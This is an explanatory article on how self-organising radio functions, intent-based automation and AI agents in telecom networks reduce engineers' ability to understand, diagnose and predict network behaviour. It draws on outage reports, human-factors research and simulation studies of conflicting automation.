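# Loss of Operator Comprehension in Self-Managing Telecom Networks

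## What engineers need to know to run a telecom network

A telecom network carries calls, messages and internet traffic over radio masts, cables and routers, and uses computers to keep track of subscribers. The company that runs it is called the operator, and the operator's engineers configure, tune and repair the equipment. Software now does much of this work. Mobile networks adjust many of their own radio settings, and since about 2024 operators have begun using AI agents to investigate faults and make some repairs. These agents use a language model to plan steps and work with tools. Engineers still have to deal with whatever the software cannot handle.

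Engineers running a telecom network need operator comprehension, which is the ability to know the network's state, explain its behaviour, and predict what an intervention will do. Its absence shows most in an outage. In July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its wireless and wireline services nationwide. Its staff needed about 14 hours to pinpoint the cause, a filter they had deleted themselves, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024). Investigators rarely measure comprehension directly. Their reports give times, log entries and decisions, from which readers usually have to infer what the engineers understood at each moment.

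### The path of a call

A mobile call begins in the radio network. Each mast divides the area around it into sectors, and the phone connects to a sector of a nearby mast. The call then passes to the core, a group of computers that verify the subscriber's identity, track the phone's location, and set up the connection. On a 4G network, voice travels as data packets, and a part of the core called the IP Multimedia Subsystem supports the calls, as T-Mobile's *update for customers on network issues* (2020) explained after that subsystem was overloaded.

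Emergency calls take a longer route. The US Federal Communications Commission's *March 8th, 2017 AT&T VoLTE 911 Outage Report and Recommendations* (2017) describes how they travel through AT&T's network. Once the network recognises the number 911, it sends data about the call, but not the call itself, to one of two subcontractors, Comtech or West. The subcontractor uses the caller's location to work out which emergency call centre should answer, adds that information and returns the data. A gateway at the edge of AT&T's network checks the sender's address against a list of trusted addresses. AT&T then delivers the call to the local telephone company that serves the call centre. A single call can therefore depend on three or more companies and on a short list of addresses that few people ever look at.

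Before a phone can make ordinary calls, it has to register. It identifies itself with its SIM card, and the core checks that identity against a subscriber database and records the phone's location. In a 4G core, the mobility management entity handles these requests. They are a modest load when spread through the day, but after an outage very many phones try to reconnect at once, and this registration storm can overload a core that has only just recovered. Xona Partners count such storms among the most common causes of mobile outages. The usual defence is to throttle the mobility management entity so that phones reconnect gradually. Engineers restoring a network therefore have to consider what a few million phones will do in the next minute, as well as the original fault.

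Routers connect these parts of the network. Distribution routers sit between the equipment that connects customers and the core routers, which carry all the traffic. Each router receives packets and forwards them using a table that lists which neighbour leads towards which addresses. Routers fill in these tables automatically by exchanging information through routing protocols, two of which matter for the outages described later.

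Networks run by different organisations exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network advertises the addresses it can reach to its neighbours, which pass the routes on until every large network has routes to the whole internet. Within a single network, routers can use Open Shortest Path First (OSPF). Each router sends out a description of its own links, which the others relay, so that every router can build the same map and compute the shortest paths across it. T-Mobile uses OSPF on the routers that connect its masts to the rest of its 4G network, according to an FCC passage that an engineer quoted on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG). A routing fault can therefore cut off service across a region even when every mast there is working.

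BGP also carries far more routes than OSPF. It handles roughly a million routes for the entire internet, while OSPF normally handles only those inside one company's network. On the routers that connect the two, engineers set filters to control which routes pass between them. They can also cap the number of routes a core router accepts. Without a filter or a cap, too many routes can exhaust a router's memory and processor and crash it.

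Engineers need a management network, the set of connections through which they inspect routers, masts and core computers and change their settings. It may run over the same routers and cables as the customers' traffic, which is cheaper, but then one failure can take away both the service and the means of repairing it. Out-of-band access avoids this by providing a management network that still works when the main one is down. Xona Partners recommend that operators separate the two networks physically as well as logically, and that they give the network operations centre (NOC), where staff watch the alarms, a backup connection from another company. Such a link earns nothing until it is needed, and the engineer on the NANOG list wrote of having often "battled senior mgmt" for the money.

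### How engineers find a fault

Suppose that calls fail across one region at 2:10 a.m., and alarms reach the NOC from several hundred masts. So many masts are unlikely to have broken in the same minute, so the engineer on duty looks for something they share and finds a pair of distribution routers. The routers' logs show that some routes vanished at 2:08. The engineer then checks the change tickets, which describe, rate and authorise each planned change. Two are open that night, one for a software update on the routers and one for a new filter. The filter could explain the missing routes, but the update probably couldn't. The engineer can test this explanation by checking whether the missing routes are the ones the filter blocks. If they are, the engineer rolls the change back by restoring the earlier configuration, and watches whether the masts come back into service.

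Each step can go wrong. One broken router sets off alarms on everything that depends on it, which makes the useful alarm hard to find. Xona Partners advise operators to install software that ranks alarms and suppresses the unnecessary ones set off by planned changes. The most important logs may be on a crashed router that nobody can reach. Operators like to bundle changes into one maintenance window, a few quiet hours at night, and each extra change is another possible cause of a fault. Rolling back the wrong change wastes time and gives the engineer one more recent change to consider.

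Some routers can restore their old configuration automatically if the engineer doesn't confirm a new one within a set time. This helps when a change cuts the engineer off from the router that needs repair. It gives less protection when the damage appears elsewhere, because the engineer may still have access to the changed router, see nothing wrong there, and confirm the change.

### What it means to understand a network

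The engineer in the example knew the state of the network (which routes were missing), could explain its behaviour (the filter had removed them) and could predict the effect of an intervention (removing the filter would restore the routes). Operator comprehension has these three parts, and an engineer can have some of them without the rest.

AT&T's 911 outage of March 2017 shows how an error about the network's state can lead to a wrong prediction. The company's inventory system held a copy of the list of trusted addresses, but the copy was missing Comtech's addresses. The list on the live network was correct, so emergency calls went through and nobody noticed the mismatch. Then, during work on an unrelated project, AT&T made a change that pushed the faulty copy onto the live network. Nearly all its customers with 4G voice service lost 911 for five hours, and about 12,600 people who tried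 to call could not get through in the normal way. The FCC reported that AT&T could not establish when or why the wrong record had entered the inventory. An engineer who fully understood how emergency calls were routed could still have approved the change, because the record they would have checked was wrong.

Engineers can lack comprehension in at least four ways. Sometimes the operator never had the knowledge because only the vendor that built the equipment has it. Operators commonly buy routers from more than one maker. Xona Partners point out that these products differ in how engineers configure them and in some of their default behavior, so engineers who work on one maker's routers also need to know the other's to troubleshoot effectively. If no one on staff has that knowledge, the operator depends on how quickly the vendor's experts join the troubleshooting call.

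Skills also fade without practice. An engineer who diagnosed routing faults every week ten years ago, but has since watched software do it, may still remember the principles but be slower at applying them.

Even the most skilled engineers need current data about the network to use what they know. If the management network fails along with the main one, or the monitoring system stops collecting data, their screens will be blank or outdated.

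Finally, the network can change faster than engineers can update their understanding of it. When software alters settings around the clock, what an engineer correctly understood at the start of a shift may be wrong by the middle of it, even though every tool works and every engineer is competent.

In an outage report, all four causes tend to look like a long gap between the first alarm and the right diagnosis, but their remedies have little in common. More training won't help a team that cannot reach its routers, and a team with excellent out-of-band access may still lack knowledge that only a vendor has. It therefore helps to identify which causes contributed to a slow diagnosis, and often there is more than one.

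### Why automation makes taking over harder

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how skills fade. It is about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Papers in this field call the person at the controls the "operator", but in telecoms that word means the company, so "controller" means the person here.

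Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human controller as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The controller is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. In practice, the controller watches the automatic system and, when it fails, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced controller brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. But physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Controllers also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less burdened than usual.

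Running a network also requires knowledge. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly forget what they are taught in a classroom if they don't practice it. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would have no chance to acquire those skills.

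Besides this long-term knowledge, a controller keeps in mind what the process is doing now and what it will do next. This understanding takes time to build, so controllers of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have time to do this and has to make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge thinks the weakest part of the arrangement is relying on the controller to keep watch. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making people write down readings does not help much, since they can copy numbers without taking them in. The company also installed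 the computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the controller cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation can also hide a fault as it develops. A controller that corrects for a drifting value keeps the reading normal until the drift is too large to correct, so the failure appears sudden. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene and so get little practice. Simulators help, but neither they nor written procedures can cover faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge remarks that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

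The point about manual skill applies least to telecoms, since nobody controls a router by hand the way a plant worker controls a valve. The points about diagnosis, the working picture and hidden faults seem to carry over well. So does Bainbridge's distinction between processes that people can cheaply shut down and those, like an aircraft in flight, that they must stabilise while they run. A national network is the second kind. However, the paper is an argument based on other people's studies and contains no measurements of its own. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, revisited it with case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that ironies persisted, though their paper was also a critical reflection rather than a test.

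In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how people perform when automation fails. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that either advised on decisions or made them, and varied how much control each person kept. When the expert system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with poorer situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from acting to passively following. Researchers call the effect the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The Texas Tech University thesis *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness and Performance*, citing Endsley and Kiris, defines it as a reduced ability to do a task manually after the automation has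 failed.

In a later experiment, reported in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) divided control more finely, into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They assigned each function to the person, the computer or both, which produced ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen, in four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, the automation cut out three times at random, and each time the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the screen froze three times while the student answered questions about what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. These questions roughly match the three parts of operator comprehension.

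*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reported that, while the automation worked, students handled the most boxes when they made the plans and the computer helped to carry them out. They handled fewer when they and the computer generated the options jointly. But taking people out of the implementation harmed their recovery when the automation failed, so the arrangement that works best in normal operation can prepare people poorly for a failure. Automation did not always lower awareness. Students understood the situation better when the computer selected the option, perhaps because they had more attention to spare.

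The participants were students playing a simple game, and ten minutes is too short for any skill to fade, so the experiment is evidence about the working picture rather than the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Participants also had one minute for each takeover. Engineers in a large outage usually have hours, enough time to rebuild a picture of the network if they can still reach the equipment and know how to interpret its output.

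## How mobile networks tune their own radio settings

When an engineer changes a setting, a change ticket usually records who did it and why. Software has also been changing radio settings in mobile networks since about 2010, long before operators had AI agents. It does this through the self-organising network (SON), a standardised set of functions that automatically configure, tune and repair a mobile radio network. Most of these functions are simple enough for an engineer to understand individually from a one-page description, but it is harder to work out what several of them have done to the same cell.

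### Why operators wanted it

Each sector of a mast serves an area called a cell. A cell has hundreds of settings, such as its transmission power, the tilt of its antenna and the signal levels at which a phone should move to another cell. In the mid-2000s, engineers tuned these in a slow cycle. They collected statistics from the network, drove around taking measurements, worked out better values and loaded them.

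*Use Cases related to Self Organising Network, Overall Description* (NGMN Alliance, 2007) sets out why a group of mobile operators wanted to automate this work. Networks already had too many settings to tune cheaply, and in many regions operators would soon be running 4G alongside 2G and 3G with no extra money for operations. They also expected customers to install large numbers of small base stations at home, wherever they liked. The European research project SOCRATES (2009) added that engineers dealt with failed cells late, manually and poorly.

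Operators often left handover settings as they were at launch because updating them cost too much, according to ETSI's *Self-configuring and self-optimizing network (SON) use cases and solutions* (2010), the European edition of a report by the standards body 3GPP. So in many places SON would have replaced these launch settings rather than careful manual tuning. The old values may have been poor, but engineers could look them up and expect them to stay the same.

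The NGMN Alliance's *Recommendation on SON and O&M Requirements* (2008), written by staff from T-Mobile, China Mobile, Vodafone and other operators, set out what vendors should supply. The alliance wanted the self-organising functions ready before operators started building 4G, partly because new networks tended to go through a long unstable period. 3GPP wrote the standards, including *TS 32.500* (2010), which covers neighbour lists, handovers and the self-healing of base stations, among other things. Load balancing and handover tuning arrived with Release 9 of the standards, according to the overview *From 4G to 5G* (2017), and both remain in 3GPP's *TS 28.313* (2024) for 5G.

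3GPP standardised what base stations measure and the messages they exchange, but largely left the algorithms to vendors. An engineer can therefore use the standard to look up what a function measures and which settings it can change, but not why it chose a particular value.

### What the functions do

| Function | Input | Decision | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic neighbour lists | Phones' reports of nearby cells; handover statistics | Which cells belong on the list | A new neighbour list |
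| Cell identity assignment | Identities already in use nearby | Which identity avoids a clash | The new cell's identity |
| Handover tuning | Connections lost around the time of a handover | Whether phones move too early, too late or to the wrong cell | Handover margins, waiting times and offsets |
| Load balancing | Load in the cell and its neighbours | Whether to shift phones to a quieter cell | Handover thresholds |
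| Energy saving | Traffic demand | Whether the network needs an extra-capacity cell | The cell switches on or off |
| Compensation for failed cells | Signs that a cell has stopped working | How its neighbours can cover the gap | Changed settings in the neighbouring cells |

A cell needs an accurate neighbour list because the network uses it to decide which cell can take over a moving phone's connection. Operators can restrict the function that automatically updates this list with a white list of cells it must include and a black list of cells it must leave out. The NGMN Alliance also wanted each new neighbour reported to the central management system within a few seconds.

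4G has only 504 cell identities, so cells have to share them. ETSI gives two rules for sharing them safely: no two cells with the same identity may cover the same area, and no cell may have two neighbours with the same identity. If a cell had two neighbours numbered 17, a phone could report a strong signal from 17 and the network could not determine which neighbour the report referred to.

Networks tune handovers based on when phones lose their connections and where they reconnect. If a phone loses its connection in the old cell and reconnects in another, the handover came too late. If the connection fails soon after the handover and the phone reconnects in the old cell, the handover came too early. If it reconnects in a third cell instead, the handover was to the wrong cell.

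Without a further check, this evidence can lead the function to correct the wrong cell. Suppose a phone moves too early from cell A to cell B, loses its connection there and reconnects in A. Cell A reports the loss to B, but B would receive the same report if the phone had left B too late. Under the 3GPP scheme, B therefore checks whether it received that phone from A within the last few seconds. If it did, B sends A a message that the handover was too early.

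Neighbouring base stations exchange figures on how busy their radio channels, hardware and cable links are, along with an estimate of their spare capacity. Each vendor calculates that estimate in its own way. The load-balancing function then triggers handovers earlier or later to even out the load.

Energy saving applies only to cells that add capacity, and the cells that provide basic coverage stay on. Compensation for failed cells may be the function most likely to hide a fault in the way Bainbridge described. If neighbouring cells cover the gap well, customers complain less, and the clearest remaining sign of the fault may be unusual settings on several healthy cells.

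Engineers keep some control over this tuning. For handover settings, the operator defines a permitted range and the base station picks a value within it. A draft note in the ETSI report suggests limits of −10 to +10 dB for one related setting, in steps of 0.2 dB, which gives the software up to 101 values to choose from. The note also calls for a fixed value that the base station can use when SON is off.

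### One setting and two functions

A phone changes cells according to a rule that, in simplified form, looks like this:

**neighbour signal + offset − hysteresis > serving signal**

The serving cell is the one the phone is using. Hysteresis is a margin that keeps phones from bouncing between two cells of similar strength. The offset makes a neighbouring cell count as stronger or weaker than it is. Signal strength is measured in dBm, a logarithmic scale on which −95 is stronger than −97. In a real network, the condition also has to hold for a set time.

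Suppose a phone receives its serving cell at −95 dBm and a neighbour at −97 dBm, with a hysteresis of 2 dB. The left side of the rule is −97 + offset − 2, or offset − 99, which exceeds −95 only if the offset is above 4 dB.

One evening the serving cell fills up, and load balancing sets the offset to 5. The left side becomes −94, so the phone moves. Its new cell is less busy, but the signal is about a third weaker and the old cell now interferes with it. Some calls near the boundary fail, and the phones reconnect to the old cell. Handover tuning treats these as handovers that came too early and sets the offset to 1. The left side falls to −98, phones stay where they are, and the serving cell fills up again. Load balancing sets the offset back to 5, and it keeps switching between the two values until the crowd leaves.

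Both functions are working as designed. *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, describes the same conflict. When one function overwrites another's value, the second function isn't notified. Its measurements don't show the expected improvement, so it makes the same change again in the next cycle.

Suppose an engineer looks into complaints about dropped calls and finds the offset at 1. Handover tuning may have set it a minute ago, or load balancing may have set it on an earlier evening when the neighbour was the busier cell. A colleague may have entered it by hand last year, or it may be the vendor's default. The engineer can't tell which from the value alone. If the engineer raises it to relieve the crowded cell, handover tuning may soon lower it again. An engineer who looks a few minutes later will find 5 instead,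 and may conclude that load balancing is simply too aggressive.

This engineer knows the state of the network but cannot explain it, and so cannot predict what a change will do. More training wouldn't help much, because the engineer has no record of which function made the change or what it was responding to. This is an inference from how the functions work. The studies in the survey measure network and algorithm performance and include little about what engineers understood.

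### Conflicts through different settings

Two functions that change the same setting are in direct conflict, which is the easiest kind to detect. In an indirect conflict, the functions change different settings that affect the same thing. For example, antenna tilt and handover offset both move the boundary between two cells. If one function controls the tilt and another the offset, each can keep reacting to the other's changes, and the boundary can swing back and forth (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023, *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*).

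Conflicts can also be implicit, meaning that nobody has recorded a link between the functions beforehand. Wadud and colleagues give the example of an energy-saving function that switches off part of a cell's capacity. The cell becomes congested and data speeds fall, which worsens the results of another function that manages service quality. Nothing in the second function's settings explains the drop, so an engineer investigating the slow data could be puzzled unless they thought to check the energy-saving function.

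Radio settings already affected one another before SON. Tilting an antenna changes the coverage of the surrounding cells and the number of phones that contact each one. ETSI notes that the operator must then check whether every affected cell still has enough capacity on the channel that phones use for first contact. An engineer who tilted the antenna at least knew that something had changed and roughly where to look.

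### Limits, priorities and locks

The simplest way to reduce conflicts is to restrict what a function may do. *QACM* (2024), a paper on resolving such conflicts, reports that earlier researchers limited the range of offsets that load balancing could set, or searched for one best value. If the operator in the example capped the offset at 3, the phone would not move, since −97 + 3 − 2 is −96. Another phone that received the neighbour at −95.5 dBm would still move. The crowded cell would lose fewer phones, but those that left would have a better signal. An engineer who found an offset of 5 would also know that load balancing had not set it.

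Operators can also give one function priority. Adamczyk and Kliks tested this in a simulation with 19 base stations, 600 metres apart, and 380 users who walked or drove. Load balancing and handover tuning ran as applications on a newer type of controller that can host software from several vendors. Load balancing changed the offsets, while handover tuning changed the hysteresis and the waiting time, so the conflict was indirect. Adamczyk and Kliks ran the simulation once with no coordination and once with each function given priority. Each run lasted 1,000 simulated seconds, and they ignored the first 150.

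When handover tuning had priority, handovers fell by more than 7%, but the network blocked more calls because crowded cells could not hand off enough phones. When load balancing had priority, blocked calls fell by more than 7% and average user satisfaction rose by 0.7%, but handovers increased, including those that bounced a phone between two cells, and more connections failed. Adamczyk and Kliks preferred giving handover tuning priority because it harmed the other measures less.

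I would be wrong to treat either rule as removing the conflict.

Each one determines in advance whether customers will have more blocked calls or more failed connections. Someone at the operator has to make that choice, and engineers who later investigate either problem need to know about it.

Effects were also fairly small in other simulations. Wadud and colleagues describe a central controller that weighed the preferences of several learning functions. The weighting improved results by up to 7.7% in an artificial test with two functions, but by only 2% in a simulation of a network in Hamburg. In a five-cell simulation, a function that reported false preferences lowered overall performance by 10%.

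All the SON studies in the survey are simulations. The largest had about 60 cells, most involved only a few types of function, and several papers omitted details needed to repeat the work. The studies show that conflicts can reduce network performance under the simulated conditions, but a live national network has far more cells and less predictable traffic, so the percentages may not apply there.

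A lock keeps software from changing a cell or a setting. Operations teams need cell locks, priorities among their scripts and a manual override, according to the trade magazine Pipeline. 3GPP's *TS 28.627* (2018) includes a use case for allowing or prohibiting load balancing. Locks can also help with diagnosis. The engineer in the example could lock the offset at 1 and watch for an hour. If calls stopped failing while congestion grew, that would suggest that the offset was causing the failures. But if someone forgets to remove a lock, it becomes another unexplained setting.

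### Coordinators and decision logs

A coordinator is software that evaluates requests from SON functions together. The NGMN Alliance asked for one in 2008 to manage interference between cells that use equipment from different vendors. The European project SEMAFOUR later set out to manage many SON functions as a single network, without conflicts. In one design in the survey by Wadud and colleagues, base stations send proposed settings to a central coordinator, which predicts the effect of each combination and recommends some of them to the operator, who makes the final decision.

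*Coordination of autonomic functionalities in communications networks* (2012) approaches the problem through control theory. It models the functions as control loops and describes their combined behaviour with a differential equation. A much simpler model than the paper's shows why this is useful. Let x and y be the distances of two settings from their ideal values. Each function corrects its own setting, but the other setting also disturbs it, with strength k:

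dx/dt = −x + ky

dy/dt = −y + kx

If k is zero, both errors shrink and the settings reach their ideal values. Adding the equations gives d(x + y)/dt = (k − 1)(x + y), so if k is greater than 1, the combined error grows. Two functions that each passed their tests alone can therefore make a network unstable when run together. A coordinator has to adjust their corrections so the whole system settles. *Distributed coordination of self-organizing mechanisms in communication networks* (2013) applies this approach to three functions running on several base stations.

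Coordination can improve the network without helping an engineer understand it. A decision log is more useful for understanding. The system that Adamczyk and Kliks propose stores every change with its time, the application that made it, the cell or user it affects, the settings involved and how long the change should last. The log is meant to help software detect conflicts, but an engineer could also use it to see that two functions had been changing the offset in turn all evening.

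Such a log shows what set the value to 1, but not the failed calls that led to it. Wadud and colleagues describe a more recent prototype that also records the predicted effect of each proposal and links the decision to what happened afterwards. The prototype took an average of 15.4 seconds per decision, fast enough for settings that change slowly. It cannot guarantee that the predictions are accurate.

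### How operators have used SON

SON can run as a closed loop, in which the software measures the network, chooses a change and makes it without human approval, or as an open loop, in which a person approves the change first. The NGMN Alliance, which represents mobile operators, required both options for settings that affect service quality, so that staff could choose between approving changes by hand and letting the software make them and report afterwards. An early 3GPP standard, republished by the Japanese standards body ARIB, includes a use case called "Transition from Open Loop to Closed Loop", which suggests that operators were expected to start by approving changes and later stop doing so.

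Pipeline described the open loop as one of several features meant to "calm operators' nerves", since engineers could approve or reject each improvement. Reviewing every change becomes impractical in a large network. An operator with 30,000 cells and ten neighbours per cell would have 300,000 offsets. If the software proposed changing 1% of them each day, engineers would have 3,000 proposals to review. They would probably approve most of them in batches or without much thought. An engineer who approved an offset of 5 might also not know that another function had asked for 1.

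Evidence about engineers' trust in SON is thin and comes mainly from vendors and the trade press. A contributor to RCR Wireless News' *Self optimizing networks* (2011) recalled that when the idea was new, radio engineers were sceptical and operators "even more so". Nokia's *Machine Learning*, which promotes one of the company's SON products, acknowledges that trust in fully autonomous tuning takes time and says the product lets experts monitor and influence what it does. Nokia's *The path towards autonomous network operation*, an article mostly about internet networks, blames a culture among operators of mistrusting machines with all but the most basic tasks. It cites an industry estimate that over 80% of operators were still at the lower autonomy levels in 2022. Nokia sells automation, so it has a reason to treat caution as a cultural problem. Engineers may have a better reason to be cautious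 if they have seen a setting change back overnight without explanation.

Operators were more positive about the future. *Survey results report on OSS closed-loop automation* (van der Lande, Kiritharan and Chakravarty, 2022) found that all the operators surveyed considered closed loops feasible in the medium term. However, the survey covered automation in general, and operators who consider closed loops feasible may not yet trust them in practice. None of these sources gives figures for how many operators ran SON as a closed loop, or how often engineers switched functions off.

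The SON conflict studies are simulations, so they also can't establish whether SON functions have caused service failures in live networks. Such failures could be hard to recognise. An offset that swings between 1 and 5 might cause a few dropped calls at the edge of one cell, which would look much like poor coverage. It would not set off several hundred alarms at once, and an engineer without a log of the changes would have little reason to suspect the software.

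## From scripts to AI agents in network operations

SON functions adjust a fixed set of radio settings. Operators automated the rest of the network, including its routers and core computers, in a different order. Software first repeated engineers' commands, then generated the commands itself, and now sometimes determines how to investigate a fault. At each step, engineers specify less of what the software will do and approve it in more general terms.

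### What each step handed over

An engineer who needs to add the same filter to 400 routers can write a script, a list of commands that a computer runs on each router. A template does the same but leaves blanks for details that differ, such as each router's address. The engineer still writes every command, can read the script beforehand to see what it will do, and normally approves each run through a change ticket. Software takes over only the repetition, which prevents typing mistakes but spreads any error in the script to all 400 routers. Engineers can also combine scripts into playbooks with conditions, such as restarting a port if its link fails twice in an hour.

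In the 2010s operators began to add central controllers, which keep a map of the whole network, use it to compute the paths that routers previously worked out themselves, and send the routers their settings. The engineer describes a result, such as two connections that never share a cable, and sees the controller's map and its proposed changes. The engineer approves the request or a batch of changes rather than each command. The engineer's predictions can now be no more accurate than the map, and a controller with a faulty map could spread the error as widely as AT&T's inventory system did in 2017.

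An intent states a goal and leaves software to choose the route and settings. In an interview for Fierce Network's *7 ways AI is changing the network engineer's job*, Regan Ireland of the Australian operator Telstra described the engineer's work as defining the intent, guardrails and constraints rather than "a specific configuration on a device". The engineer mainly sees whether the network is meeting the goal, and approves either the software's plan or only the intent.

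The O-RAN Alliance, a group of operators and vendors, wrote specifications that move some of the radio network's control software out of the base station. Applications from different companies can then run side by side on a shared controller, and an operator may be the first to run two particular applications together. One type of controller handles control loops that take between 10 milliseconds and a second, and another handles slower ones. Engineers choose the applications and write the policies that guide them. They see performance figures and whatever the applications log. They can approve an installation or a policy, but nobody can approve the individual decisions of a loop that may run 100 times a second.

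An AI agent chooses the steps as well as carrying them out. Given an alarm, it might read router logs, look up recent change tickets and compare traffic figures before proposing a cause, in an order no engineer specified. Engineers write the agent's instructions and decide which tools it can use. They see its log and its explanation, and approve either every action or only those the operator considers risky. Engineers can find out what a script will do by reading it in advance, whereas with an agent they can read its limits in advance and its log afterwards.

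Operators still use the older tools. An agent can pass a request to a controller, which fills in a template and runs a script, so an engineer may have to trace one changed setting through four systems.

### One intent, from goal to settings

Suppose a hospital sends ultrasound images over the mobile network to a specialist elsewhere in the region, and the operator has promised to keep delay below 20 ms. Software handles this intent in five stages.

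The first is translation, in which the software turns the promise into something it can measure. It interprets 20 ms as the one-way delay across the operator's network for 99% of packets, then divides this into 10 ms for the radio link, 7 ms for routers and cables, and 3 ms for the core. If each part exceeds its share for a different 1% of packets, up to 3% could arrive late. To guarantee 99% overall, each part has to keep within its share for about 99.67% of packets. An engineer who later finds that figure in a radio policy may not realise that it comes from the hospital's 99%.

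Some operators have doubts about this stage. In a report on intent-based operations, TM Forum (2026), the industry association that defines the autonomy levels, found that about a third of respondents thought AI was not yet advanced enough to translate business intents.

The planner then works out how to meet the goal. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond. The hospital's current route is 600 km long, which takes 3 ms, and queues in the routers can add 5 ms, for a total of 8 ms against a limit of 7 ms. A 200 km route would reduce the total to 6 ms. The planner picks the shorter route and reserves 15% of the capacity of the two cells that cover the hospital. Other plans would also have met the goal, so from this stage on an engineer can't derive the settings from the intent without a record of why the planner preferred this plan.

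The software then tests the plan on a digital twin, a software model of the network, and checks it against fixed rules, such as never reserving more than 20% of a cell. It finds that an energy-saving intent switches off one of the two cells at night, and adds an exception to keep it on. In an open loop, an engineer sees a list of changes and a predicted delay of 17 ms. The engineer can judge whether the changes look safe, but can't tell from this summary whether the twin matches the real network.

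During execution, controllers convert the plan into commands for each vendor's equipment, apply them in order and undo them if a test fails. The radio controller, the router controller and the energy-saving function may each log their own part of the change.

The software keeps monitoring as long as the promise lasts. After a few weeks, the hospital opens a new ward, delay rises to 22 ms, and the software raises the reservation to 18%. Then a nearby factory buys a similar promise, and the software raises the reservation to 20% to serve both customers.

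The link between goal and setting is hardest to trace here. An engineer looking into slow data for other customers finds 20% of the cell reserved, although the plan a colleague approved said 15%. Neither intent alone accounts for the 20%, and no person chose it. If the hospital cancels its contract, the engineer can't simply remove the reservation, because the factory now depends on it. Tracing the setting would require a record of every intent that relies on it and of the measurement behind each change.

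### The autonomy levels

TM Forum grades network autonomy from 0 to 5. The middle column below condenses the definitions in IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, and the right-hand column lists what they imply for engineers.

| Level | What software does | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring | Make every change |
| 1, assisted | Runs a specific repetitive task that someone set up in advance | Decide when to run it and do the rest |
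| 2, partial | Runs closed loops on specific equipment, under certain conditions, by fixed rules | Write the rules and handle everything outside them |
| 3, conditional | Senses changes as they happen and adjusts some parts of the network under programmable policies | Revise the policies and coordinate the different parts |
| 4, high | Makes decisions across several parts of the network, using predictions and continuous learning | Set goals and limits, and deal with exceptions |
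| 5, full | Runs closed loops for all services throughout their life, including in partners' networks | Have no routine part in operations |

The scale's definitions cover what the software does but not what engineers understand. So a level 4 network that records the reason for every change could be easier to diagnose than a level 2 network full of rules whose writers have left.

Automation levels also differ widely within an operator, which a single number doesn't show. Roberto Kung of the French operator Orange told the IBM researchers that it makes no sense "to force Level 4 everywhere". Orange runs its service for linking companies' offices at level 4 and chooses a suitable level for each of its other areas. According to the same study, many parts of operators' networks stop at level 3 because data gaps or regulation outweigh the return from going further.

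### Where operators stand

The claim that 6% of operators have reached level 4 comes from that IBM study, which TM Forum and the research firm Oxford Economics helped to produce. They asked 200 executives in the US, the UK, Germany, India, Singapore and Australia to grade their own organisation's network in 2025, so the 6% represents 12 people. According to the study's key findings, 6% of operators "report having" such a network, but TM Forum's chief executive writes in the foreword that 6% "currently operate" one. The survey also left out China, where China Mobile has been one of the most active users of TM Forum's grading tool.

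The other executives in the study mostly chose lower levels. About 7% put their network at level 0, 31% at level 1, 35% at level 2 and 22% at level 3, for an average of 1.9. 22% expected to reach level 4 by 2028.

TM Forum's own survey, of 125 people at 80 companies, found 21% at level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, TM Forum's March 2026 report placed most operators between levels 2 and 3. The article also cites a study by the consultancy Accenture that put 79% of operators at level 0 or 1, about twice the share in the IBM survey. These results conflict, so the studies probably covered different kinds of company or applied the levels differently.

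Results for single areas are more informative. Since 2024, 45 operators have used TM Forum's tool to grade at least one part of their operations, according to Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*. The average scores were 3.9 for energy saving, 2.7 for fault management and 1.9 for network change management, which runs from setting up a service to upgrading equipment. TM Forum has checked and published about 40 assessments, from 13 operators. The rest are self-assessments, and operators choose which areas to submit. TM Forum judged the tool too subjective and is revising it.

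An operator can announce level 4 while the industry average stays near 2 because the announcement may cover only part of its network. In Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks*, 20% of surveyed operators reported level 4 or 5 in selected areas, but Bain put most operators at level 1 or 2 across their whole networks.

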